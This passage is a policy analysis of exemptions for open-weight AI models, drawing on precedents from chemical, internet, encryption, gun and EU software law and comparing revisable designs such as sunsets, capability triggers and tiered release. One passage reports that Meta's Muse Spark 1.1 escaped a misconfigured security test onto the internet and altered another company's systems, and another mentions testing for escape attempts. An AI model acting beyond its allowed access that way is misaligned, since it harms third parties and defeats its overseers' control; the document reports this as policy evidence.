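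The illustration extends a finding by economists in the 1970s that planners choose irreversible development too often if they consider only average outcomes and ignore what they may learn later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the irreversible development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests around Paris for a ring road. Waiting has an additional value, called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

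Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, model the decision as a choice over two periods. If the project proves harmless, the later benefits are the same whether it goes ahead now or waits, so they don't affect the choice. Going ahead now is right only if the immediate benefit exceeds the probability of harm times its size. This model matches the case in the illustration where repeal is impossible (r = 0) and a needless restriction always ends (q = 1). The immediate benefit is 1 and the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the legislature should wait. If the possible harm were 4, the expected harm would be 0.8, and the legislature should go ahead even though it could never reverse the decision.

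Critics of exemptions can therefore appeal to this result only if waiting keeps the choice open. The mirror argument denies that it does, claiming that q is low. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) allows for irreversibility on both sides. A regulation has costs that society can't recover, but it also prevents damage, which has benefits that society would otherwise lose for good. The theory doesn't determine which is larger, because that depends on the particular policy.

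The case for waiting also assumes that people can learn about the danger without going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann contrast research on the medicinal uses of wild plants, which doesn't require clearing the land, with the search for oil off the California coast, which requires drilling. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for some early development is stronger.

Open-weight models involve both kinds of learning. A developer can test for dangerous capabilities before publication, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss for malicious tasks. But no test shows how many people will misuse a published model, how well defenders will adapt, or what useful things others will build with it. Fisher and Hanemann add that a little development may provide most of the information, which would favour releasing weaker models first. A country that restricted its own developers could also learn from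 Chinese releases.

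## What happened to earlier exemptions in technology law

Congress took 40 years to end an exemption for older industrial chemicals and 22 years to narrow one for websites. A US agency closed a gap in gun law much faster, after the number of untraceable guns police reported in crimes rose twelvefold in four years. By contrast, American export rules gained an exemption for published encryption code, and EU legislators widened one for open-source software before passing the law that contained it. Each side in the debate over AI exemptions can therefore cite a precedent.

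### Older chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review new chemicals before companies sold them. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* explains that these entered the official inventory without being checked for hazards. EPA could restrict a new chemical if it "may" present an unreasonable risk, and could judge this from similar substances. For an existing chemical, EPA had to find that it "will" present such a risk, which required conclusive data on that substance.

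Nobody could have reviewed 62,000 chemicals before letting factories continue to use them. Exempting them probably also helped the law pass. Environmental Law Reporter's *In Anticipation* (1976) describes the version that cleared a House committee in June 1976 as an industry-supported substitute. At the time, Congress seemed at risk of failing to agree for the third time in five years.

Most of American manufacturing came to depend on the exempted chemicals, and EPA could do little about them. It could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were substantially exposed to it, and it often lacked the data to show either. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2009) of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, testified that a testing rule took two to ten years and that EPA had issued them for only about 200 chemicals.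 EPA had restricted just five existing chemicals since 1976. It also spent ten years on a rule to phase out asbestos, a known carcinogen, but a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. According to *TSCA 2.0* (Schmidt, 2016), the judges thought EPA had failed to consider less burdensome measures, such as labels. The agency never attempted another comprehensive ban under the old law.

The European Commission could face a milder form of this problem if it wanted to classify an exempt AI model as posing a systemic risk, though it can test published weights itself.

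*Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) reports that members introduced at least one reform bill in every Congress from 2005 onwards. None passed until the chemical industry changed its position. States had begun to fill the gap with their own laws, such as Washington's ban on certain flame retardants, and companies that sold nationwide found the differences hard to manage. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, from the industry's main trade group, also mentions waning public confidence in EPA's assessments.

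The 2016 reform requires EPA to review existing chemicals, lets it order tests directly, and frees it from having to choose the least burdensome restriction. In return, the industry got limits on new state laws. The review is slow, however. The law calls for at least 20 evaluations at a time, each lasting up to three years, so reviewing the 90 chemicals on EPA's priority list could take more than 13 years.

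*What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick) credits the reform with nationwide bans on many uses of hazardous solvents and of chrysotile, a form of asbestos. But in September 2026, the same appeals court that had rejected EPA's earlier asbestos rule struck down the agency's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found that substantial evidence did not support EPA's risk assessment. Ending the exemption gave EPA the power to act, but the agency still has to defend its rules in court.

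### Websites and their users' posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996 in response to a ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* explains that a New York court had treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory message because the company screened its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

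Nearly every service that carries users' posts came to rely on Section 230's liability shield. One was Backpage, a classified advertising site. A Senate investigation found that many of its advertisements were related to sex trafficking, some involving minors. Backpage had used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by young victims. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed the shield from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Jurecic (2022), in *What Happened the Last Time Congress Amended § 230*, calls it the first major revision of Section 230 in more than two decades. Over the next few years, members of Congress introduced more than 50 further bills to amend or repeal Section 230, but they couldn't agree on what was wrong with it.

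FOSTA also shows how removing an exemption can go badly. The government seized Backpage before the president signed the bill, and charged its executives under other laws. By June 2021, federal prosecutors had charged FOSTA's new crime in only two cases. Craigslist closed its personal ads section two days after the Senate vote because it thought the legal risk was too great. In a survey by an advocacy group, 33% of sex workers reported more violence after the law passed. The survey can't establish the cause, though three police departments also recorded more prostitution arrests in 2018. GAO found that the online sex trade had scattered across many sites, some abroad, which made trafficking harder for the FBI to investigate.

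Open-weight models could follow the same pattern. If a legislature replaced an exemption with vague liability, cautious developers might withdraw harmless models while people who wanted dangerous ones downloaded them from abroad. Requiring specific tests before release would carry less of this risk, because developers would know how to comply.

Courts have narrowed Section 230 without waiting for Congress. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the law can be a defence against liability but doesn't protect a company from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Masnick (2026), who defends the law, objects that its main purpose was to get weak cases dismissed early.

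### Published encryption code

American export rules generally exempt publicly available software, but in the 1990s the government withheld this exemption from encryption programs because it didn't want foreign adversaries to have codes it couldn't break. This restriction started the dispute over encryption. Anyone could send a printed book of encryption code abroad, but posting the same code on the internet required a licence.

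Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He sued in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program's source code. In December 1996, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. An appeals court agreed in May 1999. But BXA, the Commerce Department's export agency, told exporters that the decision was on hold and the controls still applied, and the appeals court then decided to rehear the case before a larger panel.

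In January 2000, before that rehearing, the government began allowing developers to publish encryption source code online if they notified it by email. The engineer Phil Karn had brought a separate lawsuit over code on disks. He writes in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he let a court dismiss the suit because he had in practice got everything he wanted. Companies and privacy groups had both pressed for the change, according to Congressional Research Service (2001), so the lawsuits were only part of the pressure.

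The exemption for open-source encryption code came into force about five years after Bernstein sued and has lasted almost 27 years. In 2021 the Commerce Department also dropped the email notice requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods. Few people regard the exemption as a mistake, and withdrawing it would be very disruptive because open-source encryption now protects much of the internet's traffic.

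### Unfinished gun parts

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers firearms and their frames or receivers, the parts that hold the firing mechanism. For years the federal firearms agency, ATF, treated many unfinished frames as ordinary metal or plastic. The law has to draw a line somewhere between raw material and a gun, and Americans may generally make guns for their own use. Companies began to sell kits, without serial numbers or background checks, that buyers could finish at home.

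Police reported about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in crimes in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025). In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated kits and nearly finished frames as firearms. Sellers had to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds and ages.

A kit producer, a retailer, two individuals and a gun-rights group sued over the ATF's "ghost gun" rule. They won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) notes that the challengers based their case on the wording of the Gun Control Act of 1968, not on the constitutional right to bear arms. Howe's *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"* adds that the justices left room for later disputes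 over particular products.

The majority relied partly on how little work remains for the buyer, who can finish some frames in minutes with ordinary tools. A regulator could similarly argue that the EU's ban on nudification systems covers a file containing only model weights if anyone can use free software to turn it into a working undressing tool in minutes.

The rule works because it applies to companies that sell kits, so it is less effective against people who make guns from digital files. Police believe the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare came from a 3D printer rather than a kit, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*. Copies of a published AI model are hard to regulate for the same reason.

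### Open-source software in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The European Commission's September 2022 proposal exempted open-source software only if people developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. In the preamble, "commercial" included charging for technical support. Volunteers and non-profit foundations feared that charging for support or having a business sponsor would give them the same duties as a large manufacturer.

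Many companies already depended on software from open-source foundations, and the foundations had staff who could lobby. In April 2023 a group including the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative published an open letter asking for changes to the EU's proposed Cyber Resilience Act. The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal that November, 14 months after the proposal, and the final law appeared in 2024.

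The EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source contributors who don't sell the software and creates a category for organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source projects intended for commercial use. These "stewards" must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some serious problems, but they don't face fines. Companies that build the software into commercial products must meet the full requirements.

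The exemption was relatively easy to renegotiate because it was not yet law. Nobody had built a business that relied on the Commission's draft, and legislators still had to vote on a text. The final law also gives duties to organisations that fall between volunteers and manufacturers, which a simple choice between exempting open source and regulating it would have missed.

### The five cases compared

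| Case | Who relied on the exemption | Pressure for change | Time before the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals | Most manufacturers | Failed asbestos ban, environmental groups, conflicting state laws | 40 years | EPA must review existing chemicals |
| Section 230 | Websites that carry users' posts | Backpage scandal | 22 years | Shield removed for sex trafficking |
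| Published encryption code | No one at first, as the government withheld it | Lawsuits, companies, privacy groups | 5 years from Bernstein's lawsuit | Exemption created, and still in force |
| Unfinished gun parts | Kit sellers and hobbyists | Rise in reported crime guns | 54 years from the 1968 law, 5 from the 2017 count | Kits and nearly finished frames treated as firearms |
| EU open-source software | No one yet under the new law, though many used the software | Campaign by open-source organisations | 14 months from proposal to deal | Exemption widened, light duties for stewards |

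Five cases can't show how often legislators revise exemptions, especially since the selection deliberately includes both exemptions that lasted and exemptions that were reversed. Histories also tend to omit exemptions that nobody disputed. The cases can only suggest which circumstances help or hinder revision.

A visible disaster does most to end an exemption when people can trace the harm to it. The Backpage investigation identified one company that had used Section 230 as a defense against its victims, and police can see that a gun has no serial number. Asbestos had killed people for decades, but the public scandal didn't give the EPA the legal power it needed. Harm is much harder to trace to an open-weight model, so an exemption for these models could remain in place while causing a lot of damage. A dramatic attack traced to one published model could quickly lead legislators to end the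 exemption, though they might do so with a law as poorly drafted as FOSTA.

Organised opponents mattered in every case, but in chemicals they needed the industry to change sides. State laws made the federal exemption less valuable to the companies it benefited. AI companies also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and the July FRONTIER Act offered a similar exchange, federal duties in return for overriding state laws. So far the states have put less pressure on AI companies than they did on chemical companies, because New York and Illinois largely followed California.

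An agency that can reinterpret a law doesn't have to wait for the legislature. ATF and the Commerce Department both changed their rules within about five years of serious pressure, but EPA had no such power over existing chemicals. For AI, the European Commission can revise its guidelines on which licences qualify for the exemption and designate individual models as systemic risks, but it can't remove the exemption from the Act. Agency changes are also easier to undo than legislation, so a company that loses an exemption this way may wait for the next administration.

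Constitutional rights could make an exemption for published weights much harder to withdraw in the United States than in Europe. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that courts disagreed about whether free-speech protection covers encryption code, generally depending on whether judges saw the code as expressive or functional. Weights look more functional than source code because nobody can read trillions of numbers to learn how a model works, the way programmers read code. However, researchers do study and publish weights, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question. Courts might also uphold a duty to test a model but strike down a ban on publishing it.

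### How often AI rules have changed

By comparison with chemicals or websites, AI rules have changed very fast.

| Rule | When it changed | Direction | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule on model weights, January 2025 | After four months | Abandoned | Published weights were exempt already |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Amendments agreed at signing | Loosened | Well-funded developers with little revenue escape the main duties |
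| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | After just under two years | Mostly postponed, with two new prohibitions | Exemption unchanged, but the prohibitions cover open systems |
| US federal testing programme, June 2026 | After two months, and again in the autumn | First narrowed, then much stricter | Exempt since August, position since October unclear |

These changes are not evidence that exemptions are easy to withdraw. Most removed or delayed duties, as one would expect if restrictions were easier to reverse than exemptions. None clearly took an exemption away from open-weight developers, although the EU's nudification ban imposed a new duty on some of them.

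The rules were also so new that few people had adapted to them. Path dependence develops only after people adapt, so these revisions are a poor test of it.

The age of earlier exemptions at their first revision also doesn't help predict what will happen to the open-source AI exemptions. Two years after Congress passed the chemicals law, EPA hadn't begun reviewing new chemicals, and an observer could not have known that the exemption for existing chemicals would last another 38 years. Encryption rules changed repeatedly while they were in dispute. Responsibility moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and again that October. The resulting exemption has lasted ever since. Frequent early revision can therefore precede a long period of little change.

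California may provide a better test, because the lower compute threshold in AB 1 would end an implied exemption that some developers have had since January 2026. If the bill passes over their opposition, that would be some evidence that legislators can withdraw an exemption. It would be weak evidence about older exemptions, because developers would have relied on this one for little more than a year.

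## Exemptions written so that they can be changed

The chemicals and gun cases suggest that an exemption is easier to revise when the law already gives someone the power to revise it. Legislators can let an agency move the boundary, set an end date for the exemption, or make it depend on test results. With any of these designs, they have to plan for falling costs that bring more capable models under the exemption, copies that nobody can recall, and beneficiaries who resist change.

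### What the European Commission can change alone

Article 97 of the EU AI Act lists the provisions that the Commission may amend by delegated act, without new legislation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the list includes the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and the criteria for designating individual models. It doesn't include Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6), which contain the open-source exemptions. The Commission could therefore remove a model from the exemption by lowering the threshold, but only the legislators could require developers below the threshold to document their tests.

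The Commission holds these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers then renew for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke them at any time. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state, including France and Germany, which have pushed for a higher threshold. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

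That is slow compared with how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. If the Commission adopted an act on the day a closed model showed a dangerous new ability, an open-weight model might have the same ability before the act took effect.

The Omnibus of 2026 did not change the threshold, but the Commission may still plan to revise it. In 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its simplification reforms.

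The Act also schedules reviews. In its original wording, the European Commission's *Article 112* requires a yearly review of the prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses, a report on transparency duties and supervision by August 2028, and a general review by August 2029. The last two repeat every four years. The open-source exemption is not among the listed topics, though the general review could cover it. If the compute needed for a capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, it falls to 1/81 in the four years between general reviews.

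A legislature could avoid the wait by writing a falling threshold into the law, but it would soon be absurdly low. Suppose the EU had cut its threshold to a third each year from August 2024 to keep covering the same capabilities. By August 2029 it would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. The threshold would still be set to cover capabilities that were advanced in 2024, few of which look dangerous now.

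### Designating one model at a time

The Commission can also classify a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel now exists, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair.

Under *Annex XIII*, the Commission considers a model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This threshold suits hosted services better than open-weight models, because a company that downloads weights from a repository doesn't have to register with the developer.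 An open-weight model could therefore be in use all over Europe without reaching the threshold.

Designation is a good answer to falling costs because it doesn't depend on compute. Its weakness is a lack of information. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the Act's standard of "high impact capabilities", even below 10^25 FLOP, but a developer below the threshold has no duty to run the tests that would reveal those capabilities. The Commission or the panel would probably notice an open-weight model after its release. Designation would then oblige the developer to assess risks and report incidents, and it would affect later versions, but it wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

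A developer that thinks the Commission has made a mistake can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Six months of duties meant for the largest laboratories could be a serious burden for a small company.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause is the most direct answer to organised resistance because it ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. An exemption's beneficiaries then have to find a majority to keep it, and its critics only have to prevent that. The Commission's delegated powers, by contrast, continue if nobody acts.

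American experience suggests that an expiry date is only a partial solution, since the outcome suited the industry concerned in both of the following cases. Congress gave its 1994 ban on assault weapons a ten-year limit and let it lapse in 2004. In 1998 it barred new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

The invented numbers used earlier to compare exemptions with restrictions can show when a sunset helps. The exemption yields 1 in the first period whatever happens, and another 1 in the second if it proves harmless and continues. There is a 20% chance that it proves harmful, with a loss of 10, or 5 if it ends in time. Let h be the chance that legislators renew a harmless exemption and b the chance that they renew a harmful one. Then:

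value of an exemption with a sunset = 1 + 0.8h − 0.2(5 + 5b) = 0.8h − b

| Design | Harmless exemption renewed (h) | Harmful exemption renewed (b) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset, 30% chance of a needed repeal | Continues anyway | Continues unless repealed | 0.10 |
| Sunset, legislature rarely passes anything | 30% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Sunset, strong lobby but evidence counts | 90% | 50% | 0.22 |
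| Sunset, lobby wins almost regardless | 90% | 90% | −0.18 |

A sunset clause is useful if legislators are much more willing to renew a harmless exemption than a harmful one. They need evidence to tell the two apart, so the clause works better if the exemption also requires developers to keep records that legislators can examine before they vote.

A short term would also force legislators to consider falling compute requirements. On the threefold estimate, the compute needed for a capability falls about tenfold in two years. But a start-up raising money for a training run wouldn't know which rules would apply when the model was ready. Legislators would also have to decide what happens to models published before the expiry date. They could demand paperwork or new tests from the developers, but neither would change the copies people had already downloaded.

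### Capability triggers

Under a capability trigger, a model is exempt unless tests show that it has specified dangerous abilities, such as taking over a protected network unaided. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, is an example. Cheaper training doesn't weaken the rule, because a model that cost a tenth as much to train still has to pass the same test.

The difficulty is deciding which models to test. Few volunteers who post a fine-tuned model could pay for a biological evaluation. A workable law would need a cheap screen first, perhaps a standard benchmark or a low compute threshold, and would reserve the expensive tests for models that the screen flags.

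Meta's Muse Spark shows why an exemption based on openness is hard to defend. According to Tech Policy Press, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during security testing because a contractor had misconfigured the test, and then altered another company's internal systems. In August 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Excusing the new version from testing because it is open would make little sense, since more people will be able to run it.

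Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American company tested its model Inkling before publishing the weights. The company gave early access to four outside organisations, which looked for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking abilities, and attempts to escape control. It also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no better at dangerous tasks than other open-weight models.

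This is a serious test, but it has the same moving baseline as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines accepts that it isn't enough for a model to be no more dangerous than the most capable ones already available, so it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. It hasn't yet settled what evidence should stop a release, which a statute would have to specify.

### When an open-weight model fails

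If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters and try again, even after launch. An open-weight developer has to act before publication, because once the weights are out, someone who wants the failed version will keep it. The developer can retrain the model without the dangerous material, publish a weaker version, or offer the model only as a hosted service.

A pass is therefore provisional for a closed model but final for an open one, even though people will keep finding better ways to use the model. If a law withdrew the exemption from any model that averaged at least 20 steps in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 would pass with its average of 17. If better agent software later added four steps, K3 would exceed the limit, but copies would already be widespread.

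So the limit needs a margin for the fine-tuning, tools and inference compute that people will add over the following years. Nobody knows how large that margin should be. A wide margin would hold back many harmless models, but that mistake is easier to correct than permanently letting through some dangerous ones, as a narrow margin would. As Thinking Machines points out, a model that is too risky to publish today may become acceptable once defences improve.

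### Tiered release

A developer can still give people limited access to a model that fails a safety test. In their report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on how safe a model has been shown to be. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't expose the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

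The argument for common thresholds is that developers now set their own. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the risks Anthropic was worried about, so the comparison is better evidence that developers differ in how cautious they are than that the two models are equally dangerous.

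Thinking Machines would add a tier in which customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, a service it sells. Customers can adapt the model almost as freely as if they had the weights, while the company can still monitor use and withdraw access.

Hosted tiers are reversible, but downloads for verified researchers are much less so, because a single leak makes the weights public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone posted them on a public forum. A law with tiers should therefore treat a restricted download almost as strictly as a public one if the model is dangerous enough.

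Tiers also don't guarantee that everyone eventually gets access. Özcan and colleagues concede that future models may be too capable to release openly in any safe form, which would leave most of the world without them.

### Monitoring with a power in reserve

The United States considered a different approach in 2024, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department for recommendations on powerful models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received more than 330 comments, according to Meyer and Tsang's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. It weighed restricting, monitoring or simply promoting such models, and in July 2024 it chose monitoring.

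NTIA's *Recommendations* describe a three-step process in which the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. For each risk, officials would keep a list of early indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses, from controls on physical materials to a ban on publishing certain weights.

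The main early indicator would be the abilities of closed models. NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway" and argued that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model. It also warned against relying on model size. Biden's order had defined the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, but within months Meta released an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

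Both supporters and critics of open models could accept this plan because it kept restriction possible but imposed none until the evidence justified it. But NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. NTIA also didn't examine in detail whether existing law allowed the restrictions it wanted to keep available.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Part of the first step survived, as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has since evaluated Chinese open-weight models. There is no public sign that the government adopted the thresholds or prepared the responses. NTIA had also recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights become public, but the White House framework of August 2026 reportedly exempted open-weight models from review.

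CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, so the evidence arrived in time. But there was no threshold for acting on the results, and the American government had no obvious power over a Chinese company's release.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The leading American laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an antitrust waiver in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). In October, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposed in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that a laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight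 models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The protection could be valuable because laboratories that agreed to delay a dangerous model couldn't be sure how a court would judge the agreement. American law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead (2025) lists output restrictions and information sharing among the possible problems, and reviews reforms that would give companies more certainty.

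The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. The proposal would give developers a steady alternative, and it puts the evaluation before publication, when it can still change the outcome. The government could also withdraw the protection if a laboratory broke its promise, though this wouldn't bring back weights already released.

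This could go wrong in several ways. A schedule creates pressure to approve a model that is due for release. Unless the law defined "capable" carefully, a laboratory might meet its commitment with models too weak to be of much use. Cooperation against distillation could also shut out smaller companies that train on the laboratories' output. And a small developer with a cheap but dangerous model has little use for antitrust protection, so it would have little reason to accept the trade.

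### Objections to changeable rules

Uncertainty about the rules hurts small developers most. A large company can employ lawyers to follow each revision, but a start-up may abandon a project because the rules could change before it finishes. Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as an early test of whether a law can adapt and still be predictable. To reduce uncertainty, regulators could apply each change only to training runs that start after it, though this would leave a longer gap in coverage. They could also let developers argue that a rule shouldn't apply to their model. Bertuzzi reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supports combining a mechanism like this with a revised threshold.

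Most of the designs also depend on tests that are still immature. If a company follows an official European standard, regulators presume it complies with the law. But by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date. The Commission instead relies on the voluntary code of practice, which carries no such presumption. A weak test may be worse than none if passing it gives a developer legal cover for a release it would otherwise have considered more carefully.

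Flexibility can also help the best-organised lobby. A technical decision about a threshold attracts less public attention than a law, and large laboratories have the staff to influence how officials write a test. They could ask for procedures that rivals can't afford, while open-weight companies could ask for easy ones. Publishing the test methods and results would make both kinds of lobbying harder, although some details of biological tests have to stay secret. Evaluators should also not depend for their income on the companies they assess.

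None of the designs controls a release from abroad. The EU can designate a foreign model, but it can't retrieve the copies, and the Manhattan Institute's trade offers nothing to Moonshot. NTIA said that restrictions on weights depend on other countries agreeing to similar ones. Foreign releases also complicate capability triggers. Blocking an American model prevents little harm if an equally capable Chinese one is already available. But raising the trigger with every foreign release would let the world's least careful developer set the standard. A legislature could let officials waive a failed test when an equivalent model is already public and require them to publish their reasons each time.

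### The designs compared

| Design | Who triggers a change | Falling costs | Irreversible release | Organised resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power over the threshold | European Commission, subject to a veto | Can follow them, but slowly | Helps only with later models | Avoids a new law, but governments can block the change |
| Scheduled evaluation | The calendar, then legislators | Too infrequent | Helps only with later models | Puts the question on the agenda, and legislators still have to act |
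| Designation of one model | European Commission, on its own or after an expert alert | Works below the compute threshold | Usually comes after publication | Targets one developer, which can contest it |
| Sunset clause | The calendar, unless legislators renew | Forces a regular look | Helps only with later models | Puts the burden on beneficiaries |
| Capability trigger | A test result | Cheaper models face the same test | Strong if the test comes first and has a margin | Moves the dispute to the design of the test |
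| Tiered release | A test result, then the developer or regulator | Depends on testing cheaper models too | Hosted tiers are reversible, downloads are not | Offers developers more than a yes or no |
| Monitoring with a reserved power | Officials, when indicators cross a threshold | Tracks them through the capability lag | Works only if officials act before open models catch up | Weak, because officials have to start the restriction |
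| Antitrust trade | A laboratory that claims the protection | Misses small developers | Evaluation comes before publication | Buys cooperation, but creates a new benefit to defend |
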